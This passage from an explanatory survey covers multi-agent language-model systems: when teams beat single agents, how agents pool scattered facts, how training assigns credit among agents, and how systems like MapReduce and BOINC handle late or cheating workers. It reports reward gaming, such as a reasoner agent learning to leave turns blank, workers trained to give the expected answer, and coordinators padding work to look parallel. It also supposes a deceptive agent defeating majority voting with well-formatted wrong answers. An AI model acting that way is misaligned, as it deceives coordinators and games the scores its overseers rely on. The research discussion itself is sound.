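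This fits the experiment on microtask programming, in which the crowd received definitions of each function's inputs and outputs. It also shows that isolation isn't useful in itself, because a subagent with vague instructions is worse off than an agent that can look back at the whole task.

Subagents had a larger advantage when the main agent's context was crowded. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues added descriptions of irrelevant tools, accuracy fell more slowly with subagents than without them. On over 80% of tasks, the stronger models' longest context was shorter with subagents. But using subagents took considerably more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information it already had.

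To make the new packages, the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex on the tasks three times, then used an AI coding tool to turn its successful attempts into packages. They left out the 23 of 87 tasks for which this produced none. The subagents were therefore following procedures from agents that had already solved the same tasks, which a coordinator facing a new task wouldn't have. Both methods used the same packages, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them, but the experiment provides little evidence about tasks nobody has solved yet.

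### One agent or a team with the same budget

A team of agents often uses more computation than a single agent, and more computation alone can improve an answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate this effect from the effect of teamwork. They gave teams and single agents the same maximum total number of working rounds, so each team member got fewer. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

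The teams came in four types. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a coordinator assigned subtasks and checked the results. In a third, the agents discussed the task among themselves, and the last type combined a coordinator with discussion. The table shows how the average scores of the best and worst types compared with a single agent's:

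| Task | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% higher | 57% higher |
| Research on the web | 9% higher | 35% lower |
| Ordinary office tasks | 6% higher | 11% lower |
| Fixing reported software problems | 2% lower | 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% lower | 70% lower |

On the remaining task, using a computer through typed commands, separate agents did 2% better than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator did 19% worse.

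The financial tasks required agents to collect information from several sources. A single agent examined the sources one after another, often not in enough depth, while a team could investigate several at once. The average score rose from 0.349 with a single agent to 0.631 with a team that had a coordinator.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step changes what the next one can be. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team split the same task by assigning the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The others used up part of the budget on messages.

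Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often agents fail. When they counted failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. Checking by a coordinator seems to help, but much less than the first two figures suggest.

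Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, teams become less useful as models improve, because a better model leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct while coordinating still takes work. The threshold is uncertain, though, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the effect behind the threshold is no longer statistically clear after correcting for related observations, and that Kim and colleagues present it as a practical rule, not a law.

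Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. Each team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to use the company's database and one to advise on policy. Yang and Shi wrote down their plan before the experiment and set a firm but generous limit on the tokens each team could produce per conversation, about five to six times what a single agent typically used.

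The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic checks, and about the same in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In two cases, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so by the 45% rule, a team should have helped. Instead, the team did worse by 13 points in one and 22 in the other. In the worst case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3% of the phone company's problems alone and 10.7% as a team. The team ran out of tokens in 68% of those conversations. When the token limit was removed in the three cases where the single agent's success rate was 45% or lower, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

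A design fault explains some of this. Only the database agent saw the descriptions of the database tools, so the planning agent wrote its orders without them. As a result, the database agent carried out only a quarter of the planner's record changes exactly as ordered. Some orders named tools that didn't exist, and others gave the wrong names for a tool's inputs. When Yang and Shi let the planner see the descriptions in a small trial, the share rose to 72%, but they didn't repeat the full experiment. Their results therefore count against this team of agents more than against teams in general. They also illustrate how easily a coordinator can write bad subtasks when it doesn't know what its agents need.

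Other comparisons that Yang and Shi review mostly favour single agents too. In an experiment by Tran and Kiela (2026), a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and others (2026) found that teams designed automatically usually did worse than a vote among five separate answers from one model, even when the team cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions.

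It is less clear how newer models change the benefit of using a team. Yang and Shi cite several papers in which that benefit shrinks as models improve, as the 45% rule predicts. Their own experiment couldn't show whether stronger models lose more from teamwork, because the results varied too much between combinations of model and company. Very long documents may be an exception, since GPT-5.4's OOLONG score still fell by a third between 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. Models reading a whole document alone have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but splitting the document still becomes competitive at some length.

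### Facts scattered among agents

In most of these tests, a coordinator could decide who saw what. Sometimes the information is already split among the agents, and they have to pool it. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, group decisions in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong choice.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All three know the same three strengths of Ann's and one of Ben's. Each also knows one more strength of Ben's that the others don't. So each person counts three strengths for Ann and two for Ben, although together they know four of Ben's. If they begin by comparing preferences, they will all say Ann and may never discover their mistake.

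People often fail to combine facts that are split among them. A 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew. Groups with the facts split among their members were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a similar test for language models. It has 65 decisions, some taken from the experiments with people and others generated automatically. Each agent gets the shared facts and a private clue, and the agents talk before deciding. The right choice is clear only if they put their clues together.

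Across 15 models from four families, groups often had all the facts they needed and still agreed on the wrong answer. Larger models and models that reasoned better weren't reliably better at pooling what they knew. So a newer model may solve harder problems alone without being much better at sharing information in a group.

These agents had an easier job than agents in factored cognition would, because they knew what they were deciding and could talk to one another. But nobody had told them to exchange facts before opinions. In the hiring example, a coordinator who asked each person for a full list of strengths would see that Ben had more. That works because the coordinator knows in advance what kind of fact matters, which isn't the case in Ought's example of the activists' ages.

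### Checkable answers and cooperative agents

All of these experiments used tasks with answers that the researchers could check. They needed those answers to score the results, and several also needed them to build their systems. Meyerson and colleagues chose their model and the number of votes by measuring errors on moves whose right answers they knew. Xu and colleagues chose chunk sizes by scoring a few documents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues wrote their packages from attempts that had passed the tests, and Sandlund's training examples came with correct solutions. A coordinator facing a question like the one about eye surgery couldn't do any of this. Without knowing how often her agents were wrong, she couldn't work out how many votes to ask for or whether smaller pieces were helping.

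The agents were also all trying to do the task. They misread lists, lost track of variables and wrote bad instructions, but none had anything to gain from a wrong answer. Some of the safeguards depend on this. MAKER can discard long and badly formatted answers because confused models tend to produce them. An agent that was trying to mislead the coordinator could give a wrong move in a correctly formatted 200-token answer, and if enough copies did the same, they would win the vote.

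Meyerson and colleagues suggest that agents with such a narrow view would find it harder to work together towards something harmful. The experiment didn't test this, because the copies had no reward of their own to pursue, but it is plausible, since an agent that sees one position in a puzzle has little information to plan with.

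## Experiments on rewarding each model in a team

One way to motivate a language model is through training, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Another is to write a promise or a threat into the instructions after training, such as an offer of $100 for a right answer. The promise doesn't change the weights and the model can't collect the money, so any effect comes from the wording.

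Training rewards are numbers, not money, so unlike pay in Holmström's theorem, they don't have to add up to the team's output. A training program can give each of 100 agents the full value of the joint result, so that none gains by leaving the work to the others, but a model trained this way can still end up doing almost nothing.

### A model that learns to leave its turn blank

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on mathematics problems. A coordinator plans the solution and monitors progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions.

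ReMA makes several attempts at each problem, compares each attempt's final score with the group's average, and applies the result to every turn in that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The right ones score 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and the wrong ones 0.58 below it. If the reasoner left a turn blank in one of the right attempts, training reinforces the blank turn as strongly as the plan that solved the problem.

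Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by hiding one turn from the model and checking how much its prediction of the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had an influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the coordinator's grew. The reasoner often left its turn blank, or copied or summarised what the coordinator had written. The pair's score on a 500-problem test went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterwards, a loss of three problems. ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 training steps.

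Telling the trained agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%. That is a gain of six problems out of 500, which is too small to show much about what instructions can do. The instruction also narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides the effect of each attempt by its number of turns so that long attempts don't dominate. If two equally successful attempts take two and six turns, training reinforces each turn of the shorter one three times as strongly. Early in training, attempts with a lazy reasoner had fewer turns, so the formula favored them.

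This explanation is incomplete, because the same division should also discourage each turn of a short failure three times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues say that short failures are penalised less, but their theorem implies the opposite. The bias therefore favours laziness only in attempts that score above average.

Their remedy removes the division and adds a reward for influence. For each turn, the program deletes the turn, measures how this changes the probability of the next one, and averages the result over turns with a similar meaning in other attempts. The reasoner can also discard its earlier work and start again. It earns a reward if dropping that work makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights:

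| Arrangement | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, same score for every turn (ReMA) | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Some of the tests are small. On one competition, the smaller model went from solving four of 30 problems to solving six. But both main parts of the remedy seem to matter. On a larger set of olympiad problems, that model scored 52.3% with the full remedy, 47.9% with the division left in, and 45.3% without the influence reward.

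Rewarding an agent for its influence on another is questionable, because a confident mistake can change the next turn as much as a good idea does. The score for the final answer has to counteract this, which is possible here because the tasks have known answers.

### A shared score that works

Sharing a score doesn't always produce lazy agents. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small model with no assigned roles. Each copy works on its own version of the task and decides for itself when to send or read messages. Every agent receives the same reward:

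R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. As in ReMA, training compares several attempts at the same problem, and here the team makes eight separate attempts.

In one task, each agent gets a private number between 1 and 99, and the team has to list all the numbers in order. Sorting them is easy, but one agent has to hear from everyone and avoid counting repeated messages twice, which gets harder as the team grows. If each number reaches a given agent 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that anyone in a team of 16 has all the numbers is below 8%.

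In the other task, agents look for the exit in a branching maze. One version has 391 rooms, and a full search can take 780 moves, which is usually more than a single agent can make. Any agent could find the exit alone, but the team saves effort if its members tell each other which branches they have searched.

When the teams had eight agents, twice as many as in training, they solved over 25 times as many number problems as the strongest alternative, so that alternative can't have solved more than 4% of them. In the maze, communication cut repeated work by nearly half. The teams also beat the same number of separately trained agents by up to 9.4 percentage points, with equal budgets for training and for each agent's tokens.

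When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own success, cooperation broke down. Sending a message uses the sender's tokens but benefits whoever reads it. A shared reward lets the sender benefit too.

The reward for success shrinks as the team uses more tokens, so an agent with nothing to add should stay quiet. If one member of a four-agent team writes nothing and the others use their full allowance, that reward rises from 0.75 to about 0.81. Silence therefore increases the average reward unless it turns more than about one success in 13 into a failure. A lazy agent in this team may be making the right choice, whereas ReMA's reasoner left work undone that would have improved the score.

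The scoring on the number task is generous because the team succeeds if any agent submits the right list, however many wrong lists the others submit. A coordinator who didn't already know the numbers would still have to work out which list to trust.

### Removing one worker and scoring again

A shared score can't show which worker made the difference. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), estimates this by hiding one worker's output at a time. A coordinator splits a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out by searching the web or running code. All of them are the same model with different instructions. Training then takes five steps:

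1. The team makes eight attempts at a question, and each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. For each worker, the program hides that worker's output, keeps the rest of the attempt, and scores the answer the coordinator now gives. The worker's credit is the original score minus the new one, so it can be 1, 0 or −1.
3. The coordinator's credit is a constant times the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.
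4. Each agent's reward is 0.9 times the team's score, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for using its tools correctly.
5. The program compares this reward with the same agent's rewards in the other attempts and adjusts the weights accordingly.

Suppose a team with two workers answers correctly. One worker finds a fact the coordinator needed, and the other reports something the coordinator already knew. If both use their tools properly and earn a tool score of 1, the first gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 and the second gets 1.0. With a shared score, both would get the same reward.

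In one example from the paper, the question was what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker found the figure for Ashkenazi Jews, 92%. When the program hid that reply, the coordinator guessed 85% from memory, so the worker got the credit.

The next table compares SHARP with a single trained agent and with MATPO, a similar team trained on a shared score. All three use Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The scores are percentages:

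| Test | One agent | Team, shared score | Team, SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need several linked facts) | 45.9 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| GAIA-text (tasks for a general assistant) | 28.0 | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts across web pages) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| FRAMES (finding and combining facts) | 30.2 | 37.1 | 37.3 |
| Average | 27.9 | 30.8 | 32.6 |

The average gain over the shared score is 1.75 points. The 14.05% gain over multi-agent methods in the paper's abstract is a relative figure averaged over several teams, including one with no training. The largest gain in the table, on MuSiQue, is seven or eight questions out of 200. Crediting only the coordinator raised the MuSiQue score from 47.0% to 47.6%, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, so most of the gain appeared when both received credit.

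Scoring all the altered attempts roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. That added about 33 hours on 64 processors over the 180 training steps. After training, the team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but it removes each worker only from the full team, so it rewards marginal contribution instead. Two workers that find the same fact can therefore both get zero credit. This may partly explain why only 13% of workers' calls in the trained system counted as useful. Another 4.4% counted as harmful, and the remaining 83% or so made no difference to the score, though some of those may have been sensible checks.

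Rewarding the coordinator with its workers' average credit has a similar drawback. A coordinator that assigns two workers to check the same fact gets a lower reward than one that assigns only one. It also gets a higher reward when it would have failed without help, so in principle training could make it depend on workers for information it could supply itself.

A second example in the paper shows how much a worker's credit depends on the reference answer. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker replied that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet, and the coordinator repeated this. When the program hid the worker's reply, the coordinator acknowledged that the parties came later but answered "Democratic-Republican". *Who Deserves the Reward?* classes the worker as harmful, meaning that the answer scored higher without its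 reply. So the worker lost credit for correcting a false assumption in the question, and training on such cases would teach workers to give the expected answer instead.

### Assigning blame for a failure

SHARP's credit is least informative when a team fails and would still have failed with any one worker removed, because every worker then gets zero. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating successes and failures differently. It contains proofs but no experiments.

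After a success, their method gives each agent its Shapley value. To find out what a smaller group of agents would have achieved, the program replays the attempt up to the first turn of a missing agent, then has the remaining agents continue without it. A judge, which can be another model, labels each of an agent's messages +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it fits the direction of the agent's overall contribution. If the agent sent k messages, the share of its credit that goes to a message with label s is

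1/k + λ(s − average label)

where λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has earned 0.6 and sent three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.2, they receive 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. The total is still 0.6, so an agent that fools the judge can only move credit between its own messages.

After a failure, another judge looks for the first message that made the attempt go wrong. It checks whether the attempt still looked sound halfway through, then repeats the check within the half where that changed, so 64 messages take about six checks. Training then teaches the model to prefer a better message at that point. Later messages that tried to fix the mistake can still earn approval.

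The allowance for repairs can make the search miss the first error. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in message 3, another fixes it in message 7, and a third makes a fatal mistake in message 12. A check after message 8 finds nothing wrong, so the search moves on to later messages and skips message 3. Finding the mistake in message 12 instead may even be more useful.

Yang and colleagues also say that an agent gets almost no reward for duplicating another agent's work. This is true when rewards are based on marginal contribution, but the Shapley value gives a copied answer as much credit as the original.

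Fooling the judges matters more after a failure than after a success. No known result limits how much reward a message can gain or lose, so a mistake that looks reasonable may go unpenalized, and training may discourage a sound but unusual step.

### Models that bargain over their shares

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) don't train the agents, which have conflicting goals, but have them negotiate promises of payment to one another. Instructions tell the agents how to reason about who benefits from whose actions. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others, and asks for or offers compensation. After the task, the agents estimate what each contributed and settle the payments.

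In the simplest test, two agents want to leave a room. If one pulls a lever, it loses 1 point and the other leaves and gains 10. To split the net gain of 9 points evenly, the one who leaves should give the other 5.5, so that each ends up with 4.5. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and sometimes cooperated with ordinary negotiation. When they reasoned about compensation only in advance, they cooperated, but whoever agreed first could end up with too much. With the full procedure, they cooperated and divided the points about evenly.

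In a longer game, four heroes fight a monster. Attacking earns a hero 2 points. Healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earns 0.5, but the team needs both to survive. The agents mostly attacked under ordinary negotiation, but with the full procedure they shared the job of drawing the monster's attention and did better as a team.

These games test whether models can bargain when their instructions assign them goals. They don't show that a promised payment makes a model's answers more accurate. The formula for the final settlement is also faulty as printed. It uses the same marginal contribution for every group an agent could join, so the average is just that contribution. If neither of the two agents could gain anything alone, the formula would award each of them 9 points, even though there are only 9 to divide.

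The last test used a simulated software company whose agents had job titles. Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a range based on its lines of code, decisions, documents and fixes. For a small calculator program, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines and made half of the fixes, but its reward was 25%, below its range of 31–47%. The chief technology officer made two decisions and also received 25%, above its range of 5–12%.

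Hua and colleagues consider the match close because most roles needed only small adjustments. But the largest error gave a senior title too much relative to its visible work, as one would expect if the division was based on ideas about what executives earn. They also call the rewards "human-assigned" at one point, so it is unclear how much of the division the models negotiated. Even the ranges measure countable output, so an agent could raise its share by writing more lines than the program needs.

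### Rewarding speed

Saving time and saving work are different goals, and a reward has to specify which one it means. Suppose a task requires 52 steps of work. A coordinator can do everything itself, or spend three steps dividing the task and two combining the answers from workers who need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The longest chain is the most steps that have to happen one after another:

| Plan | Total steps | Longest chain | Total ÷ longest chain |
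|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator works alone | 52 | 52 | 1.0 |
| Three workers | 57 | 35 | 1.6 |
| Three workers, and a fourth who repeats the 30 steps | 87 | 35 | 2.5 |
| The 30-step subtask split among three workers | 57 | 17 | 3.4 |

A penalty on total steps favours the coordinator working alone, even though this takes longest. A penalty on the longest chain favours the last plan, because it gives the coordinator a reason to divide the work, but only among workers who shorten the chain. However, it doesn't penalise adding the useless fourth worker unless starting that worker delays the coordinator.

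Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the coordinator of its Kimi K2.5 system to use parallel workers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports teams of up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps. The training uses a measure called Critical-Steps to distinguish real parallel progress from padding, and penalises the coordinator for workers that only make the process look parallel. The survey describes K2.5 as the best-documented industrial example of this training, but says outsiders can't reproduce all the details.

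Running more workers at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as coordinators and measures the average number of workers running at once and the time saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Workers may wait for one another or repeat work.

The measure of time saved, like the last column of the table, divides the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it actually took. If the sequential time includes useless work, adding the fourth worker raises the score from 1.6 to 2.5, although the job finishes no sooner. This makes the measure a poor reward for training, even if it is a reasonable way to describe a system that wasn't trained to maximise it.

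Jha and colleagues' reward penalizes total token use, so it discourages useless work more than delay. The penalty applies only to successful teams, because penalizing failures would reward a failing team for giving up early. Any success therefore earns more than any failure, but a team can still gain by being less careful. A team that uses its whole token allowance and is right 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.675, while one that uses half and is right 80% of the time gets 0.70. A coordinator who values accuracy more than this would have to lower the penalty.

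### Training on agreement

ReMA, SHARP, and the method from Jha and colleagues all start from a score for the final answer. In the experiments, that score came from questions with known answers. For a question like the one about eye surgery, peer prediction could in theory supply a score.

Honest work is stable under Dasgupta and Ghosh's version, but whether copies of one model learn it depends on where training starts. In the earlier example, two careful agents score 0.32 on average, two agents who follow a cue such as the question's length score 0.50, and a careful agent paired with a cue-follower scores zero. If a share x of the answers follow the cue, following it earns 0.50x on average and careful work earns 0.32(1 − x). Training would therefore reinforce careful work only if fewer than about 39% of the answers followed the cue at the start. Otherwise it would reinforce the cue, and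 because the copies share weights, they would all move towards it.

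## Deadlines and late answers in large computing systems

Even a well-motivated agent can be late, and the more turns a job has, the more likely it is that at least one will be late. In the earlier tree of 937 turns, suppose each turn has a 1% chance of being late, independently of the others. The chance that none is late is 0.99⁹³⁷, or about 0.008%. If the coordinator gives each turn to two independent workers and needs only one answer, both are late in one of every 10,000 turns on average. The chance that every turn produces an answer on time then rises to about 91%.

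This doubles the work, from 156 hours to 312. Waiting to see which turns are late and handing only those to new workers adds much less, about an hour and a half, because on average only about nine turns are late. But it delays the job, since about three of the tree's nine ten-minute rounds will include a late turn. If every round waits for its last answer and a replacement takes another ten minutes, the job takes two hours on average instead of 90 minutes.

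### Backup copies near the end of a job

*MapReduce*, by Dean and Ghemawat, describes a system for splitting work over large groups of ordinary computers. By 2004, Google was running more than a thousand jobs a day on it. To count how often each word appears in a large collection of documents, for example, a master program cuts the text into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes. Some machines count the words in each piece, and others add up the counts. A typical job had 200,000 pieces and 2,000 machines, or about 100 pieces per machine, so a fast machine could take on extra pieces and many machines could share the work of one that failed.

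The master, which assigns the work, contacts every machine from time to time. If a machine doesn't reply within a set time, the master gives its unfinished pieces to others. It also has them redo the pieces that the machine had finished reading, because those results are on a disk they can no longer reach. During one job, network maintenance cut off groups of 80 machines for several minutes at a time, and the job still finished.

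A slow machine is harder to deal with than a dead one because it keeps replying. Dean and Ghemawat mention disks that read one megabyte per second instead of 30, and a bug that made some computations over 100 times slower. One such machine can hold up a job when everything else is done. So when a job is nearly finished, the machine coordinating it starts a backup copy of every piece still in progress and uses whichever copy finishes first. The backups usually add no more than a few percent to the computing. Without them, one large sorting job took 44% longer.

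Backups help when the machine is slow. If the piece itself takes a long time, the copy will be slow too.

Taking the first copy to finish is also safe only if both copies give the same result, as they did for most of Google's programs. Otherwise, different parts of the final result can depend on different versions of the same piece. Suppose two language-model agents summarise the same chapter and the coordinator gives each summary to a different writer. The two writers may then contradict each other even though each followed the summary faithfully.

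### Work on strangers' computers

Unlike Google, SETI@home relied on computers it did not own. It searched radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology by sending the data to more than 100,000 home computers volunteered by their owners, according to *SETI@home* (2025), a paper by the project's team. The project's director, David Anderson, later led the development of BOINC, software that lets any scientific project use volunteered computers. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) estimates that a typical project cost about $100,000 a year to run, and that renting the same computing power from Amazon would have cost $42 million.

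A volunteer's computer may crash, return a wrong result or never connect again, and its owner may be faking the work. BOINC deals with all of this in the same way:

1. The server sends copies of a job to computers that belong to different volunteers, each with a deadline.
2. If a deadline passes without a result, the server assumes that the copy is lost and sends out a new one.
3. Once enough results have arrived, the server compares them. If a strict majority match, it accepts one of them as correct.
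4. If there is no majority, it sends out another copy. It gives up on the job after too many failures or too many results that don't match.

The limits in the last step are there because some jobs crash every computer and others never give the same result twice.

Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars and gravitational waves, required three matching results for each task in its first year and two after that (*The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery*, 2013). Volunteers returned about 176 million results for one of its searches. Requiring three per task would have taken roughly 88 million more.

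A tighter deadline can make a job finish later, because the server tries to send each job only to computers that will probably finish it in time, and fewer computers qualify. When nobody is waiting for the results, Anderson suggests a deadline of a few weeks. A volunteer whose result arrives late still gets credit if it matches the accepted one, so credit doesn't drop to zero as soon as the deadline passes.

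Running every job twice halves the available computing power, although the vast majority of computers consistently return correct results. BOINC therefore counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. It keeps separate counts for different versions of a program, because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its graphics card.

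Suppose that once a computer has N matches in a row, the server duplicates each of its jobs with probability 10/N. That is half of the computer's jobs at N = 20 and one in a hundred at N = 1,000. A volunteer who began cheating at N = 1,000 would get 99 false results accepted, on average, before the server caught one. But only duplicated jobs add to the count, so reaching 1,000 would have taken about 50,000 honest jobs, and the false results would be about 0.2% of everything the computer had returned.

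### Cheating for points

BOINC gives volunteers credit, which is points for the computing they contribute, and ranks them publicly by it. Some people cheated to get more credit, as some had on SETI@home before BOINC existed. Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that SETI@home volunteers seemed to be faking work just to rank higher. They had tampered with fewer than 1% of the pieces of work, but Anderson estimated that in some months half of the project's resources went to catching them.

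The project started processing each piece several times and comparing the results. Two Stanford students, Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov, suggested planting "ringers" in the data, items that any computer doing the work would find and report. Anderson replied that a ringer can show that a computer did its work but not that its answer is right. Golle and another researcher also proposed spot-checking volunteers against one another by assigning most pieces once and some twice or more, so that a volunteer could never tell when it was safe to cheat.

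Comparing results doesn't catch every cheat. If a job nearly always has the same answer, such as a test of whether a large number is prime, a volunteer can return that answer without running the test, and it will usually match the other results. Crowd workers who approve every photo exploit the same weakness. Anderson solves this by having the program return extra output that depends on its intermediate results, which a volunteer can't produce without doing the calculation.

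A project can't tell from a correct result how much computing it took, and credit depended on that amount. The Einstein@Home forum thread *how claimed credit determined* explains the early rule, under which a computer claimed credit in proportion to its processor time multiplied by its speed on a standard test. Both figures came from the volunteer's own computer. In August 2006, staff at Rosetta@home, a project that models proteins, removed a computer whose reported speed was about 1,000 times too high and divided the owner's credit by 1,000. In *What happened with the credits here?* (2006), the staff member who did this couldn't say whether the false speed was deliberate. The owner had since registered another computer with an impossible speed and was getting about 8,000 credits per piece of work.

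In 2006, Rosetta@home was introducing a rule that fixed the credit for each protein model completed, so reporting a higher speed no longer earned more credit (*New Crediting system*, 2006). In *How to fake out the new credit system*, a volunteer listed two pieces of work that each claimed about 209 credits under the old rule but received 23 and 24 under the new one.

A fixed amount of credit is harder to set when nobody can predict how long a job will take. For such jobs, BOINC now estimates how much computing was done from the running time and the processor's maximum speed, then adjusts for how that computer compares with others. In *CreditNew based on CPU time*, yoyo (2021) reported that some volunteers exploited this method too, by running jobs meant for eight processor cores on one. A job that needs 80 minutes of processor time takes ten minutes on eight cores and 80 minutes on one. If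 the server assumes all eight cores were busy throughout, it can give eight times too much credit. After one or two jobs, these volunteers registered the computer again as a new one, presumably before BOINC had enough data to correct the figures.

yoyo suggested paying for processor time instead, which would be 80 minutes either way. The trick of registering again wouldn't help anyone avoid the duplicate checks, because a new computer starts with no record and the server duplicates all its jobs. It worked for credit because BOINC had no record with which to correct a new computer's claims.

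### What to do when time runs out

When an answer hasn't arrived by its time limit, the coordinator has four options:

| Choice | What it costs | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Time for everyone who needs the answer | The agent is probably almost finished |
| Give the subtask to somebody else | A second agent's work, and possibly another full turn of delay | The first agent has vanished, or something unrelated to the subtask has slowed it down |
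| Accept a partial answer | The work of finding out what is missing | Each part is useful alone |
| Go on without it | Whatever the answer would have added | No single answer matters much |

A system can start a backup and still wait for the late answer. MapReduce keeps waiting for the original copy of a task after it starts a backup, so it loses no time if the original was almost done.

Collecting partial answers takes preparation. Some BOINC jobs take weeks or months, and many volunteers lose patience or stop taking part before the end. A BOINC program can upload each output file as soon as it is complete, and report its progress so that the project can give credit for part of a job. A coordinator could also ask an agent to save each finding as it goes. An unfinished list of sources on eye surgery is still useful, but half of a mathematical proof may be of no use.

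Skipping a late answer loses more work the higher it is in the tree. In the tree of 937 turns, each of the 625 agents at the bottom contributes one answer, while an agent directly below the coordinator combines the work of 125 of them. If that agent's summary is missing, all 125 answers are lost unless another agent combines them. Replacing either kind of agent takes ten minutes, so the coordinator may do best to skip late answers at the bottom and reassign late turns higher up.

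Skipping late answers can also bias the result. If 1% of the answers to a survey are late for reasons unrelated to their content, the remaining 99% are still a fair sample. But if the difficult subtasks take longest, the coordinator will be left mostly with answers to the easy ones.

### Late answers from language models

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured this bias in a simulated laboratory, where a model decided whether to accept or reject samples. If its answer was late, the system rejected the sample automatically. An on-time "reject" therefore had the same result as a late answer, so the model was useful only when it correctly accepted a sample.

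A natural way to estimate what a model contributes is to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. This is right only if late and on-time answers are equally valuable. If all the answers are valid and a share t of them arrive on time, the estimate is too high by

t(1 − t) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

When Claude Haiku 5.5 was allowed to reason under a 2.1-second time limit, its on-time answers were worth about 0.05 each, and its late answers would have been worth about 0.25. On this scale, accepting a good sample is worth about 1 and accepting a bad one about −1. If half the answers were on time, the estimate would be 0.075 per decision, but the real figure would be 0.025. The most valuable answers used more than 400 tokens of reasoning and would have been worth 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline.

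Reasoning made the model's decisions much better when there was no deadline, but under the deadline it delivered less than half as much value as answering immediately. The simple estimate had wrongly suggested that the two would be about equally good under the deadline.

When Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new decisions, they found the same kind of overestimate but not the same ranking of the two modes. They detected no clear effect of the deadline with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already made good decisions when it answered immediately. The test decisions were much simpler than most agent work, since a program could calculate the best choice exactly.

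If a model is late because a case needs more thought, a backup copy of the same model will probably be late as well. The coordinator would do better to allow more time for that case.

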